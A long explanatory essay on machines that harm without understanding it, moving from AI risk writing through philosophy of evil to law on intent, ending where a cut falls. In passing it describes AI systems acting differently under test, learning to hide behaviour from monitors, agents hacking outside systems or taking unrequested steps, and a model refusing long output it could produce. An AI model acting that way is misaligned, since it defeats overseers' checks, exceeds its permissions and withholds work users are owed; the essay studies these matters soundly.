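# Machines That Cause Harm Without Understanding It: Accident, Design and the Influence of Robot Fiction

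## What separates a machine that harms unawares from one that knows?

Artificial intelligence (AI) covers computer systems that do work for which people use their minds, such as writing, translating, planning and running equipment. These systems sometimes do harm. A program that controls a power grid can black out a town, and one that books travel can empty its user's bank account. People then tend to ask whether the system knew what it was doing, as they would ask about a human culprit. The answer affects what engineers should repair and whom a court should blame. It also bears on an older worry that a machine might one day turn on people because it wants to hurt them, which robot fiction (stories, films, series and games about artificial beings) has sustained for a century.

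Most of the argument now concerns language models, the technology behind chatbots. Nobody writes out by hand what such a model should do. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), training starts with pre-training, in which developers run billions or trillions of examples through a network of simple numerical units. A language model has to predict the next piece of text, and when it makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections between its units. As it trains, the network forms internal representations, patterns that stand for features of the data and that no programmer put there. In an image model, the early layers may learn to detect edges and the deeper ones faces.

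Post-training comes next. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as a collection of medical scans. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for outputs that the developers want and penalizes it for others. The reward may come from people's ratings or, in mathematics and programming, from a check of the answer. Specialists disagree about how far the earlier training gives the model knowledge and post-training gives it aims, and much of the dispute over harmful machines depends on the answer.

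A model only produces text. Ordinary software can turn it into an AI agent, a system that acts in the world with limited human oversight. Schneier and Raghavan (2026), in *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”*, call this software the harness, which determines when the model runs and controls its access to tools such as a web browser, a command line or a bank's payment system. They recount how the AI researcher Simon Willison asked Fable, a model from the company Anthropic, to track down a stray scroll bar in a web application. Fable found the fault after opening browsers, writing its own screenshot tool, building a page that reproduced the problem and setting up a local server to collect measurements. Willison had asked for none of these steps, and a system with that much latitude has many ways to do damage while pursuing a harmless goal.

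### Three things that "understanding" runs together

A machine can fail to understand the harm it causes in more than one way. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, imagines an agent that runs a power grid and burns out a transmission line by overloading it, because it does not know that the line needs maintenance. That agent fails to represent an effect of its action. A better-informed agent might predict that the line will burn out but represent this only as a drop in some reliability figure, not as harm to anyone. Another agent might connect the burnt-out line with the hospital and households it supplies. This agent understands the harm, in the sense that it has a usable internal representation that its action will harm someone. It can have that representation without being conscious or concerned about the harm.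 For a machine, concern need mean only that predicted harm counts against an action when the system chooses.

These distinctions give three kinds of machine. An ignorant machine does harm that it does not represent, or that it wrongly believes will not happen. An indifferent machine represents the harm and gives it no weight. A malicious machine has the harm itself as a goal. One everyday case can illustrate all three. Schneier and Raghavan imagine an agent that has to buy a ticket for a popular concert. It rents cloud servers to pose as millions of buyers in the online queue, crowding out everyone else.

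| Machine | Does it represent the harm? | What part does the harm play in its choice? | The concert ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | No | None, because the harm is missing from its picture | It represents better odds for its user and nothing about the other fans |
| Indifferent | Yes | None, although the harm is in the picture | It predicts that other fans will lose their places, and this changes nothing |
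| Malicious | Yes | The harm is what the machine is after | It floods the queue so that other fans will go without |

The ticket seller's records would look the same in every row. The machines behave differently only when circumstances change. The ignorant machine may stop if it is given the missing fact about the other fans. The indifferent machine carries on because it already had that fact. The malicious machine loses its reason to act if the queue is empty.

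A machine that causes harm unawares may stop once it understands the harm, but it may also prove indifferent. A system that has never represented a harm has never had to weigh one, so its record doesn't show how it would choose if it were better informed.

Writers on AI risk draw these lines in different places and tend not to treat ignorance as a separate category. Shah and colleagues separate "mistakes", where a system causes harm without realising it, from "misalignment", where it knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. But they define "knowingly" broadly enough to include a system with an instinctive bias, and even one whose training has led it to believe honestly that a harmful action is good. By the definitions above, the latter system is ignorant. Their grouping still makes sense for sorting risks by remedy, because a false belief instilled by training will probably need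 different training to correct it.

Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for the think tank Sapience Project, treats ignorance as a kind of indifference. Eden's main claim is that the danger from very capable AI lies in indifference and hardly at all in malevolence. Eden's examples are people who keep pigs in cramped cages because they like bacon, with no wish to enslave the species, and road builders who flatten an anthill without any hostility to ants. But Eden also counts as indifferent a well-meaning machine that doesn't know what people value and puts all of humanity on hallucinogenic drugs. That machine gives human welfare great weight but has the wrong picture of it. Correcting the picture would solve the problem, whereas more knowledge would not stop the road builders, who already know about the ants.

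### Why the diagnosis decides the remedy

For mistakes, Shah and colleagues recommend roughly what a safety engineer would for any machine: testing it, releasing it in stages, keeping it away from decisions with extreme stakes, and putting a check between its outputs and the equipment. They also recommend making the system more capable so that it knows more. They expect these measures to work about as well on AI mistakes as on human ones, so they leave mistakes out of the rest of their paper.

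To address misalignment, Shah and colleagues propose that developers improve their ability to judge what a system does and use those judgements to train it. In case the training fails, developers should also treat the system as an untrusted insider, restricting its access and monitoring its conduct. Ordinary testing is less reliable here because a machine that represents both the harm and the tester's disapproval may have a reason to behave differently in a test, which an ignorant machine does not. Shah and colleagues also warn that if developers train a system against its own monitor, it may learn to hide the bad behaviour instead of stopping it.

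The remedies conflict most clearly over capability. Making an ignorant machine more capable helps it foresee the harm it would cause, but the same change gives an indifferent machine better means of causing harm and no new reason for restraint.

People can easily mistake a machine's unwillingness for inability, as a harmless case shows. Goedecke, a software engineer who writes about language models, describes users asking OpenAI's GPT-4o to write out a thousand cases. The model would write a correct script for generating them, and it would list them all in batches of ten if the user kept prompting it, but it would hardly ever print the thousand at once. Instead, its replies called the output too long or offered a representative sample. Goedecke thinks *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper from Apple that reported a limit on the number of puzzle steps models could write out, made a similar error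 by mistaking a model that "doesn't want to" for one that can't. Someone who makes this error will look for a stronger model when a different prompt might have worked. The same confusion is more serious when a machine causes harm, because an engineer who mistakes indifference for ignorance will supply information the machine already has.

### The genie that knows

The best-known argument for separating knowledge from concern grew out of a thought experiment about wishes. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (Yudkowsky, 2007) describes an "Outcome Pump", a device that resets time until the future matches what its user has specified. The user's mother is trapped in a burning building, and the user asks for her to be far from its centre, a request that throwing her out of the building would satisfy. Yudkowsky then adds a regret button and programs the device to avoid any future in which the user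 presses it, but a burning beam kills the user before they can reach it. The pump has no mind, which makes it a nearly pure case of an ignorant machine, and it suggests that wishes go wrong because the granter is stupid.

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), attacked that suggestion in "The genie knows, but doesn't care" (2013). He argued that a machine can be neither stupid nor hostile and still not care what its makers meant. He was answering the reassuring argument that a machine too dim to see what people mean when they ask it to make them happy is too dim to be much of a threat, while people need only tell a cleverer machine to do what they mean. High intelligence implies that the machine's model of the world can include its makers' values, but not that those values are among its goals.

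Bensinger argues that makers cannot simply give a machine the goal "do what we mean", because they have to build that goal into an early version that cannot yet interpret such a sentence, using criteria they only partly understand. If they get the criteria slightly wrong, the early version improves itself in the wrong direction. The mature system can then work out what its makers had hoped for, and even that they would be horrified, but nothing in its goals gives it a reason to change. A commenter in the later online discussion *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* gives the example of a machine that is programmed to make humans happy and puts everyone on a drip of the brain chemical dopamine. The machine would understand the programmers' protests and recognise that they now regard the goal as a mistake, but they never programmed it to act on that recognition.

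Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, points out that Bensinger's machine cares intensely about the objective it received and maximises it exactly, but disregards the intention behind it. The machine is indifferent to harm because it is so faithful to that objective. People often misread Bensinger's title as describing a disobedient genie.

### What changes when training aims at meaning

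Bensinger was picturing a machine with a goal written into its code, but developers have since taken a different approach. A language model learns from human writing, and post-training then rewards it for responses that people approve of, so it practices meeting people's intentions from the start. In 2023, Barnett wrote that OpenAI's GPT-4 usually did what he intended rather than what he had literally said, and that it gave reasonable answers to moral questions. Nate Soares, also of MIRI, had once called the enchanted broom in *Fantasia*, which fetches water until the room floods, a fairly realistic picture of AI. Barnett did not expect systems of the near future to fail in that way. He concluded that one half of the problem, writing down what people value in a form that a machine can use, had turned out easier than MIRI had said, though he expressly did not claim that GPT-4 cared about those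 values.

Yudkowsky replied under the essay that he had never expected a superintelligent machine to find it hard to predict what people would approve of. He thought the difficulty had always been getting the right thing into the machine's preferences, which skill at prediction does not solve. Another participant then asked how anybody could know that GPT-4 merely predicts human preferences and does not share them, and what evidence about its inner workings would settle the matter. This seems to me the hardest question in the exchange, and nobody there produced a test. One commenter doubted that predicting preferences and having them can be cleanly separated, since developers have built the component that scores a model's answers during training from a pre-trained language model, which would give the model's knowledge and aims a common source.

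In the same discussion, Vojta Kovarik conceded that current models do care about people's preferences, but argued that the problem is to make powerful systems care *robustly*. He meant that a system should not also care about competing things, and that its concern for people's preferences should carry over correctly to new situations and hold up under much stronger pressure to succeed. He would accept as a sign of progress a model that users could not talk out of its rules, even without external filters.

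Barnett's evidence came mostly from conversation, where understanding the request is most of the task. Agents have more room to go wrong. Schneier and Raghavan, who also cite the enchanted broom, distinguish an agent that misreads its instructions from one that reads them correctly but causes harm in carrying them out, for instance by hacking an airline to secure a seat on a sold-out flight. Better language skills help with the first problem but do little about the second. Their two types describe conduct, however, and the agent that hacks the airline could be either ignorant of the harm or indifferent to it. The same uncertainty applies to the incidents of 2026 in which AI agents under test broke into the computers of outside organisations. Most of their cases are also imagined. They want a benchmark because none of the major ones measures whether a system does what its user meant. Schneier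 (2026), in *Measuring the Tendency of AI Agents to Go Rogue*, expects agents to improve on this point, as they have improved at resisting attackers' hidden instructions. He may well be right, but without the measurements neither he nor Barnett can show how much the training has achieved.

### The makers' intent is a separate matter

The makers' intentions vary independently of the machine's. Any of the three machines can arise by accident, when its makers did not want a harmful system, or by design, when they wanted it to do harm or to be able to.

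When the grid agent burns out a line, the harm is accidental and the agent is ignorant of it. Eden cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of a well-meaning team that gives a superintelligent machine the top goal of making paperclips, and the machine converts the Earth into paperclip factories. That harm is also accidental, but the machine is indifferent to it. A machine that is malicious by accident is harder to picture. Eden regards spontaneous hostility as a human trait that people project onto machines. This is a persuasive argument against machines that come to hate by themselves, but it does not rule out a training mistake, such as a reward with its sign reversed, so that the system scores points for the injuries it should prevent.

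When people intend the harm, the machine does not have to understand it. A landmine's makers want it to injure people, but the mine itself represents nothing. An AI system that helps a hacker attack a water supply because the hacker asked may represent the consequences accurately but give them no weight. A person who wanted a malicious machine could also try to train one, using damage as the measure of success. Eden's argument does not apply to that case, because the malice would not have to arise on its own.

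Policy documents already reflect part of this split. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats malicious use and malfunctions as separate categories of risk, and Shah and colleagues sort risks by which actor, if any, has bad intent. In their scheme, the human with bad intent is a user who acts against the developer's wishes, so the people involved may want opposite things from the same system.

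Improving a machine's aims does not by itself improve those of its users, and it may increase the risk of misuse. A system that faithfully does what people intend will also do so for people who intend harm. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, accept that misaligned AI could be catastrophic, but argue that well-aligned AI would still carry a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse. They think alignment methods could in principle reduce the risk of misalignment without increasing the risk of misuse, but that many current techniques plausibly do increase it.

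## Can a machine that understands nothing be evil?

Someone who misuses a machine can be condemned for it. It is less clear whether anyone has done wrong when a machine that understands nothing kills somebody and its makers meant no harm, or whether the death is more like a drowning in a flood. Philosophers have long distinguished moral evils from natural ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of Evil* (2013) defines natural evils as bad states of affairs, such as hurricanes and toothaches, that do not result from anyone's intentions or negligence. Moral evils are those that do, including small wrongs such as lies. Both are evil in the broad sense of the word. The narrow sense covers only the most despicable acts and people, and only a moral agent, a being whose acts others can judge right or wrong and who can bear responsibility for them, can do evil in that sense.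 A machine can plainly cause evil in the broad sense, but whether it can do evil in the narrow sense depends on whether it can be a moral agent.

### Why two kinds of evil seemed too few

Floridi and Sanders (2001), in *Artificial evil and the foundation of computer ethics*, argued that machines do not fit the traditional division between moral and natural evil. They define evil by the harm to the victim, so an action is evil if it damages someone or something severely and unnecessarily, whatever the agent intended. Agents and their intentions are evil only in a derived sense, because of the actions they produce.

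The line between natural and moral evil also moves. As science gives people more control over events, they come to see misfortunes as failures to prevent harm. If somebody died of smallpox today, people would ask who had let it happen. Floridi and Sanders think most of the ten plagues of Egypt would now count as human negligence. If this trend continues, all evil might eventually count as moral evil.

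Machines complicate the trend because they can cause harm that nobody chose and nature did not cause. Floridi and Sanders describe a computer-based monitor that restarts during surgery because its software is not fully compatible with other programs in use, which puts the patient at greater risk. They argue that calling this bad luck or a technical incident only admits ignorance. They therefore classify agents, meaning anything that initiates a change, by whether people created them and whether they regulate their own behaviour.

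| | Regulates its own behaviour | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | A person, an animal | A flood, an earthquake |
| Artificial | A robot, a software virus | Traffic, inflation, pollution |

Moral evil comes from people who are responsible for what they do. Natural evil comes from floods, earthquakes, animals and people who are not responsible for what they do, such as a healthy carrier who unknowingly spreads a disease. Artificial evil comes from anything in the bottom row.

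An obvious objection is that artificial evil is only indirect moral evil, because people made the machine. Floridi and Sanders accept this for pollution, which depends directly on what people do. They think a machine that regulates itself is more like a child, whose parents may share some of the blame for its conduct but do not normally take all of it. Programs that make random choices or learn from experience further weaken the link between the makers and what the machine does. Someone who hands over a coin is hardly responsible for the decisions that others make by tossing it. This part of the argument fits language models better than most software of 2001, because nobody writes out a language model's behaviour by hand.

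Floridi and Sanders then separate evil from blame. The philosopher John Kekes had argued that people can be to blame for evil acts that they neither freely chose nor understood, which meant giving up the principle that people are obliged to do only what they can do. Floridi and Sanders keep the principle and conclude that nobody is to blame for some evil acts, such as Oedipus's unwitting killing of his father. They compare artificial agents to pets, which can do terrible damage but lack the intelligence, freedom and intention that blame requires.

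Floridi and Sanders's reasoning works best for systems whose behaviour nobody could have predicted, and the monitor is a poor example. It hardly pursues goals of its own, and someone could probably have found the incompatibility by testing the programs together. By the rule they apply to pollution, the harm would then be moral evil, the fault of whoever installed the monitor without testing it.

Their "evil" also means much less than the everyday word. For computer systems, they define it mathematically, using an ordering of possible states that encodes people's judgements about which are worse. They call this ordering an entropy structure, and worse states rank higher in entropy. An action is bad from a given starting state if it leads to a state with higher entropy. It is evil if it is bad from at least one starting state, and good otherwise. The victim need not feel anything and can itself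 be a program.

### Morality without a mind

Three years later, Floridi and Sanders extended the argument from evil actions to moral agents in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004). The paper relies on the idea of a level of abstraction, the set of features an observer chooses to consider when describing a system. At a suitable level, a system is an agent if it and its surroundings act on each other (interactivity), it can change its state without a direct outside prompt (autonomy), and it can change the rules by which its state changes (adaptability). If its actions can also cause moral good or evil, it is a moral agent. Having a mind is not one of the conditions, and Floridi and Sanders call the result "mind-less morality".

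To make this work, they separate accountability from responsibility, which people often treat as the same thing. An agent is *accountable* for an event if it is the source of the event. It is also *responsible* only if it has the right intentional states, such as having meant to cause the event. A mindless system can therefore be accountable but not responsible. Floridi's later *Artificial agents and their moral nature* defends the approach as a way to deal with machines that already affect people without first settling whether those machines have feelings. For example, an investigator could trace a death to a program and withdraw the program from use on that basis.

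But whether a machine counts as a moral agent depends on the level at which an observer describes it. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, a reply from 2008, contrasts the user's view with the designer's. If a table of rules controls everything an agent does, a user who cannot see the table may think that the agent decides for itself, while the designer can look up its response. According to the paper, an agent that cannot modify its table is not a moral agent, and the designer is fully responsible for its behaviour.

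### What evil action requires

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers agree that only a morally responsible agent can do evil in the narrow sense, which rules out hurricanes and rattlesnakes. Most also think evil requires a certain kind of motive. Hillel Steiner defines evil as wrongdoing that the wrongdoer enjoys. Todd Calder thinks evildoers must want serious harm, or something they cannot have without it, for the sake of an unworthy goal. Eve Garrard thinks they give no weight to a consideration so important that their own reasons for acting should have counted for nothing beside it. An example is someone who lets a child drown to keep their clothes clean and gives no weight to the child's danger.

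Steiner's theory excludes any machine that feels no pleasure, even a malicious one. If a machine's goals count as desires, Calder's theory could include the malicious machine and perhaps the indifferent one. Garrard's description fits the indifferent machine closely, since that machine represents the harm but gives it no weight. None of these theories covers the ignorant machine, which neither wants the harm nor disregards it.

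Claudia Card defines evils as "reasonably foreseeable intolerable harms produced by inexcusable wrongs". She deliberately left out motive to concentrate on the suffering of victims. A mindless machine still can't do evil under this definition, because someone must be able to foresee the harm and have no excuse for causing it. When such a machine kills, only the people who built, bought or ran it could meet those conditions.

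### The moral zombie

In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) argues that moral agency also requires feeling. In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a person and behaves like one, but has no experiences. Véliz's moral zombie gives to charity, protects the vulnerable and betrays its friends just as people do, but without feeling sympathy or guilt. She regards algorithms as partial versions of such a creature.

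Véliz argues that the relevant kind of autonomy is the ability to govern oneself in response to reasons. The autonomy that Floridi and Sanders describe is only the ability to act without help, which a tornado also has. She argues that responding to moral reasons requires sentience, the capacity to feel pleasure and pain. Programmers could make a robot offer to carry a stranger's heavy shopping, but the stranger's discomfort would not be a reason for the robot, because it has no desire to relieve anybody and no idea how aching arms feel. Véliz thinks people can respond to kinds of pain they haven't felt themselves. Someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour because they know what pain is like.

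She also rejects the split between accountability and responsibility. She argues that identifying someone as a moral agent already means treating them as a proper target of praise and blame.

Moral understanding, in Véliz's sense, requires more than a usable representation that an action will hurt someone. A machine could predict every death from a poisoned reservoir and still lack moral understanding. On her account, an indifferent or malicious machine that feels nothing is no more blameworthy than an ignorant one.

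Véliz argues that intelligence is not enough by pointing to psychopaths, who can report what other people consider wrong but show no remorse. Psychopaths do feel pleasure and pain, though, which suggests that they lack moral emotions rather than sentience. Véliz replies that sentience is necessary for those emotions but not sufficient, and she cites research in which psychopaths who tolerated more pain also tended to be more callous. This correlation does not show that a being without feelings could never grasp a moral reason. Some philosophers think that telling right from wrong is a purely intellectual ability, and the example of psychopaths gives them little reason to change their minds.

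Part of her argument is also out of date. In 2021 Véliz wrote that nobody can persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons, and that people can only program it. Users now regularly argue with language models and often change what the models do, sometimes getting them to break their rules. Véliz could answer that an argument is just another input to a system that cares about nothing. That may be true, but her case would then depend on the machines' lack of feeling, with much less support from how they behave.

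One can reject mindless morality without accepting Véliz's view of sentience. Brey (2014) ties moral agency to knowing right from wrong and choosing freely after deliberation. He allows that future robots may be able to deliberate about morality, but expects them to lack other features of full moral agents.

### A death on the operating table

Suppose the surgical monitor has a fixed rule to restart whenever two programs conflict. It restarts during an operation, the anaesthetist misses a fall in the patient's oxygen while the screen is blank, and the patient dies. Floridi and Sanders would call the event evil, because the damage was severe and unnecessary. But the monitor cannot change its rule, so by their adaptability test it is not a moral agent. Véliz would look for responsibility among the people who designed the monitor, put it into service and were supposed to supervise it, so the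 two views have the same practical result so far.

Now suppose the monitor learned the rule from records of thousands of operations, in which a quick restart usually prevented a longer failure. This version could meet all three criteria. Floridi and Sanders could say that it is accountable for the death but not responsible, and that perhaps nobody is responsible. Véliz would still treat the monitor as a tool, and she holds people fully responsible for the tools they create and use. That is harsh if no reasonable test could have exposed the fault, because such ignorance normally excuses people.

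If the makers skipped the tests, Véliz's position looks much better. She warns that blaming algorithms excuses the people responsible and so encourages reckless design. Punishing a machine that feels and values nothing would be only for show. In both versions, an investigator learns as much from "the monitor caused the death" as from "the monitor is accountable for the death", and the first wording doesn't suggest that anyone has answered for it. Floridi and Sanders are still right that a machine may do serious harm for which no one is to blame. Their case for a third category is stronger than the one for calling the machine a moral agent.

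Aslantatar (2025), in *A new problem of evil?*, also favours a third category, but treats artificial evil as a mixture of moral and natural evil. On this view, the suffering is real even though neither nature nor a person directly produces it. Aslantatar draws a parallel with the Free Will Defence, the argument that God may permit evil because creatures with free will are worth having. Perhaps autonomous AI could be justified in the same way, despite the harm it does.

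The parallel is weak. The Free Will Defence has to reconcile evil with a creator who is perfectly good and all-powerful. As Floridi and Sanders point out, the makers of machines are fallible and possibly malevolent, so there is nothing to reconcile. People also give machines autonomy mainly because autonomous machines are useful to them. A hospital would have to justify the learned restart rule by the patients it protects and ask whether a simpler monitor could protect as many.

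### Half inside the moral community

Wilby (2023), in *Sinful AI*, follows the philosopher P. F. Strawson in explaining responsibility through the attitudes people take to one another, such as resentment, gratitude and forgiveness, rather than through a special inner property of the agent. An agent is responsible if it is fitting to hold it responsible within the practice of taking these attitudes. People take what Strawson called the objective attitude towards beings outside the practice, and try to manage, treat or control them. Engineers take this attitude to a faulty monitor, so a machine that understands nothing cannot be evil on Wilby's account either.

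Wilby is more worried about "hybrid" agents, which can reason about how to achieve a goal but have only a weak capacity for sympathy. Treating a very vulnerable person well takes a great deal of sympathy, and people may excuse someone who lacks it. But someone with only a little sympathy is still to blame for torture, because recognising that torture is wrong takes very little. Wilby applies the same reasoning to machines. He reserves "evil" for wrongs so extreme that they block the usual path from blame through remorse and forgiveness to reconciliation.

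Wilby expects hybrids to be more prone to such wrongs than fully autonomous machines, which he thinks would take a full part in human moral life. His remedy is to bring machines fully into that life, including the practice of making amends. This assumes that a machine already has some sympathy. A machine with none belongs in the same category as the monitor, however well it talks. A language model can produce a moving apology on request, so taking part in the conversation is poor evidence of remorse.

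AI researchers mostly avoid the word "evil". Beltramini (2021), in *The Government of Evil Machines*, complains that the debate about catastrophic AI has replaced the word with talk of misaligned goals. But the change helps engineers, who need to know why a dangerous machine acted as it did in order to repair it. Sceptics about the concept of evil object that it does not explain why anyone acted as they did.

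### Does thoughtlessness excuse?

The political theorist Hannah Arendt gave the best-known argument that great evil does not require evil motives. In 1961 she reported on the trial of Adolf Eichmann, who had organised the transport of Jews to the Nazi camps. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she found him "terrifyingly normal" and traced his crimes to thoughtlessness, which she distinguished from stupidity. Critics including Card and Calder dispute her suggestion that ordinary people can be regular sources of evil. But if she was right, a machine's lack of wicked motives is not enough to show that it isn't evil.

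Arendt did not think that thoughtlessness excused Eichmann, whom she counted among the greatest criminals of his time. Since Aristotle, philosophers have held that ignorance excuses people only if they are not to blame for being ignorant. A man who fires into some bushes and hits someone is not to blame if he had no reason to suspect that anyone was there, but he is if he avoided thinking about the danger, talked himself out of it or ignored signs of it. Unlike the innocent shooter, Eichmann knew the basic facts about what he was doing, because he arranged the transports himself.

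Failing to think is a fault only in someone who could have thought. The monitor could not think, and it had even less chance than the shooter to find out who might be hurt. An AI agent built on a language model is a harder case. It might have learned from medical texts that anaesthetists depend on monitors, yet restart one to install an update because nothing in its task led it to apply that knowledge. A single question might have prompted it to do so. This is much closer to thoughtlessness, but a thoughtless person also neglects a duty to consider others. Whether the agent has that duty is the point in dispute, so the comparison cannot settle it.

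Arendt's idea applies more readily to the makers. A company might dismiss reports of restarts, tell itself that hospitals will run their own tests, or never ask what its monitor does during surgery. These are ways of avoiding an unwelcome truth, and staying ignorant this way would not excuse the company.

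## How do law and formal theory treat harm that was not intended?

If a company avoids learning what its monitor does, a court can hold it accountable for hurting a patient even if it never meant to. Criminal law ranks wrongdoers by what they wanted and what they foresaw. In the United States, the best-known scale comes from the American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code* (1962), a model statute that states can adapt. According to OpenCasebook's *MPC culpability definitions*, the Code recommends that legislatures replace words such as "maliciously" and "wickedly", which have no fixed meaning, with four defined terms.

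### The four grades of guilt

The grades of culpability run from purpose, the most blameworthy, through knowledge and recklessness to negligence. People act with purpose if causing the harm is their "conscious object", a phrase that also appears in *General requirements of culpability* (New Jersey Revised Statutes, 2022). They act with knowledge if they are practically certain that the harm will follow, whether or not they want it. They are reckless if they are aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and go ahead anyway, and negligent if they are unaware of such a risk but should have noticed it. For both recklessness and negligence, the conduct must also fall grossly short of what the law expects.

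Suppose a firm tells an AI agent to cut storage costs, and the agent deletes a folder containing the only copy of a clinic's patient records. If it did this to cripple the clinic, it acted with purpose. If it wanted only the savings but had confirmed that no other copy existed, it acted with knowledge. If it thought there was an even chance of a backup and deleted the folder without checking, it was reckless. If it never considered whether another copy existed, when any competent administrator would have checked, it was negligent.

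The malicious machine therefore matches purpose. The indifferent machine matches knowledge or recklessness, depending on how likely it thinks the harm is. The ignorant machine is negligent at most, and if nobody could reasonably have known about the danger, it is not even that. But the Code grades foresight rather than concern, so a finding of knowledge would not show that an agent was indifferent. An agent that gave the patients' records considerable weight, but deleted them because it valued the savings more, also acted knowingly.

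Negligence is the easiest grade of fault to apply to a machine because it compares conduct with an outside standard. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (Rane, 2024) proposes that developers train and test models against the standard of a reasonable person, who, unlike the average person, never texts while driving. Rane cites the English case of *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), in which a man built a haystack on the edge of his land, heard repeatedly from his neighbour that it might catch fire, and said he would chance it. The court rejected his defence that he had used his own best judgement. By the same reasoning, a firm could not excuse its storage agent by showing that the agent had done its best with a poor understanding of the world. Under the Code's definitions, though, the man looks reckless rather than negligent, because he heard the warnings and decided to take the risk.

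### Judging the conduct and the people behind it

No court can convict the storage agent. As *Law-Following AI* points out, modern law addresses its commands to human beings even when it protects animals, and it treats an AI system as property. After an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, prosecutors found no basis for holding the company criminally liable and charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) discuss the case in *Operational Agency* and worry that blame in such cases falls on the nearest person, however little control that person had. The Uber case is an awkward example of this, because federal investigators named the driver's distraction as the probable cause.

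In another road case, in October 2023, a driverless car from the company Cruise dragged a pedestrian who was trapped beneath it. The car's sensors had detected and tracked the pedestrian, but its software misclassified the crash as a side impact and started the standard manoeuvre of pulling over. The car was ignorant in the exact sense that it represented the pedestrian and the collision but not that the pedestrian was pinned underneath. With no driver to charge, any fault had to lie in how people had designed and tested the car.

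Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that current AI programs do not have intentions as humans do, so a law that requires proof of intent might let everyone who uses them escape liability. For all AI harm, they want courts to ask instead whether people took reasonable care in designing, training, supervising and using the program. They also argue that a firm should not get a lighter duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI one.

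A language model asked to list somebody's crimes may invent some. Under American law, a public figure suing for defamation must prove "actual malice", meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. Ayres and Balkin think it makes no sense to look for this in a language model. They compare the model to a defectively designed product and would ask whether its makers had filtered, tested and updated it with reasonable care. The law requires proof of a guilty state of mind for human speakers partly because fear of liability for honest mistakes would otherwise silence them, whereas a program has no such fear and no liberty to protect.

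This works well for harms such as injury and defamation, where the victim suffers the same loss whatever the cause. It works less well where the intention makes the act wrong. In *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) give the example of competition law, which often forbids conduct intended to drive other companies out of business. Fraud likewise depends on an intent to deceive. Ashton and Franklin argue that such laws become unenforceable if nobody is allowed to identify intent in an algorithm.

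Ayres and Balkin would let courts presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Tort law, which covers civil claims for injury, already treats people who are substantially certain of a result as if they had wanted it. But their presumption can be too broad. If a shop's pricing program cuts prices to attract customers, a rival may foreseeably close, as routinely happens in ordinary competition. A court needs some way to distinguish this from cutting prices in order to drive the rival out of business.

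### The 2026 proposals to infer a working intention

In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) accuse Ayres and Balkin of "metaphysical denial". They argue that law has never needed to look inside a mind to find intent. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a man who had signed an agreement to sell his farm claimed he was joking, and the court held him to the sale because his words and conduct reasonably conveyed a serious offer. Courts also convict corporations, which have no minds. Gervais and Nay would use a set of factors to decide when to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, and would attribute that conduct to a human or corporate principal.

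Ayres and Balkin are closer to Gervais and Nay than the accusation suggests. Both pairs let the law ascribe intentions to software, and both hold people liable. They differ mainly over evidence. Ayres and Balkin presume an intention from what was foreseeable, while Gervais and Nay would examine how the system pursued its goals.

Mukherjee and Chang use a system's goals as a proxy for intent, its predictions as a proxy for foresight, and its safeguards as a measure of the care its makers took. If developers reward a system for getting round copyright protection, the reward is direct evidence that they intended infringement. An instruction to maximise users' engagement whatever the consequences suggests recklessness or negligence. If the logs show that the system predicted a style of conversation would probably cause distress, its developer can hardly claim the distress was unforeseeable.

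The logs are the best part of this proposal, because they record a particular warning that somebody could have read. Mukherjee and Chang go too far when they also count the "embedded knowledge" in a model's training data. Much of the public internet may be in that data, including descriptions of almost every known hazard, so by this test the developer would almost always count as having known of the danger. They also call a system's goal-directedness the encoded will of its creators, which may be fair when somebody wrote the goal down. But when training has instilled a goal that the makers did not want, the goal is evidence about the machine and only weak evidence of what its makers intended.

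In *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, Chiappetta and Mahari (2026) propose a Functional Intentionality Test to measure how far a system behaves like an intentional actor. The test scores a system from 0 to 4 on purpose, foresight, volition (starting actions unprompted), persistence over time and coherence, then averages the scores. An average of 3 puts a system at the second-highest of five levels, where they recommend much closer supervision. They have not yet validated the test. A system with no foresight but full marks on everything else would average 3.2, so a high level does not show that the system understood any harm. The score also does not depend on what the system is trying to achieve. The test may help a firm decide how closely to watch an agent, but a court cannot use it to determine whether the agent meant to cause a particular harm, such as ruining a rival.

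A more radical proposal directs liability at the machines themselves. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, argue that holding people liable will not be enough, because a capable agent may do harm without asking or telling anyone. They would have AI systems run "algorithmic corporations", which people would own but which could hold property and be sued in their own name. Damages would then take away resources that the AI needs for its goals. They stress that the agent need only respond to incentives and does not have to be conscious.

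### Intention as a lost reason

All these proposals require a way to separate what a system aims at from what merely follows. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) offers a mathematical test for this. It represents an agent's situation with a causal model, a diagram in which arrows show which variables influence others. Some variables depend on chance, one is the agent's decision, and the utility variables $\mathbf{U}$ measure how well things turn out by the agent's own standards. A policy $\pi$ is the agent's rule for choosing, and a setting $\mathbf{e}$ fixes the outcome of everything left to chance.

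By their definition, an agent that follows $\pi$ intentionally causes the outcomes of a set of variables $\mathbf{O}$ in setting $\mathbf{e}$ under these conditions:

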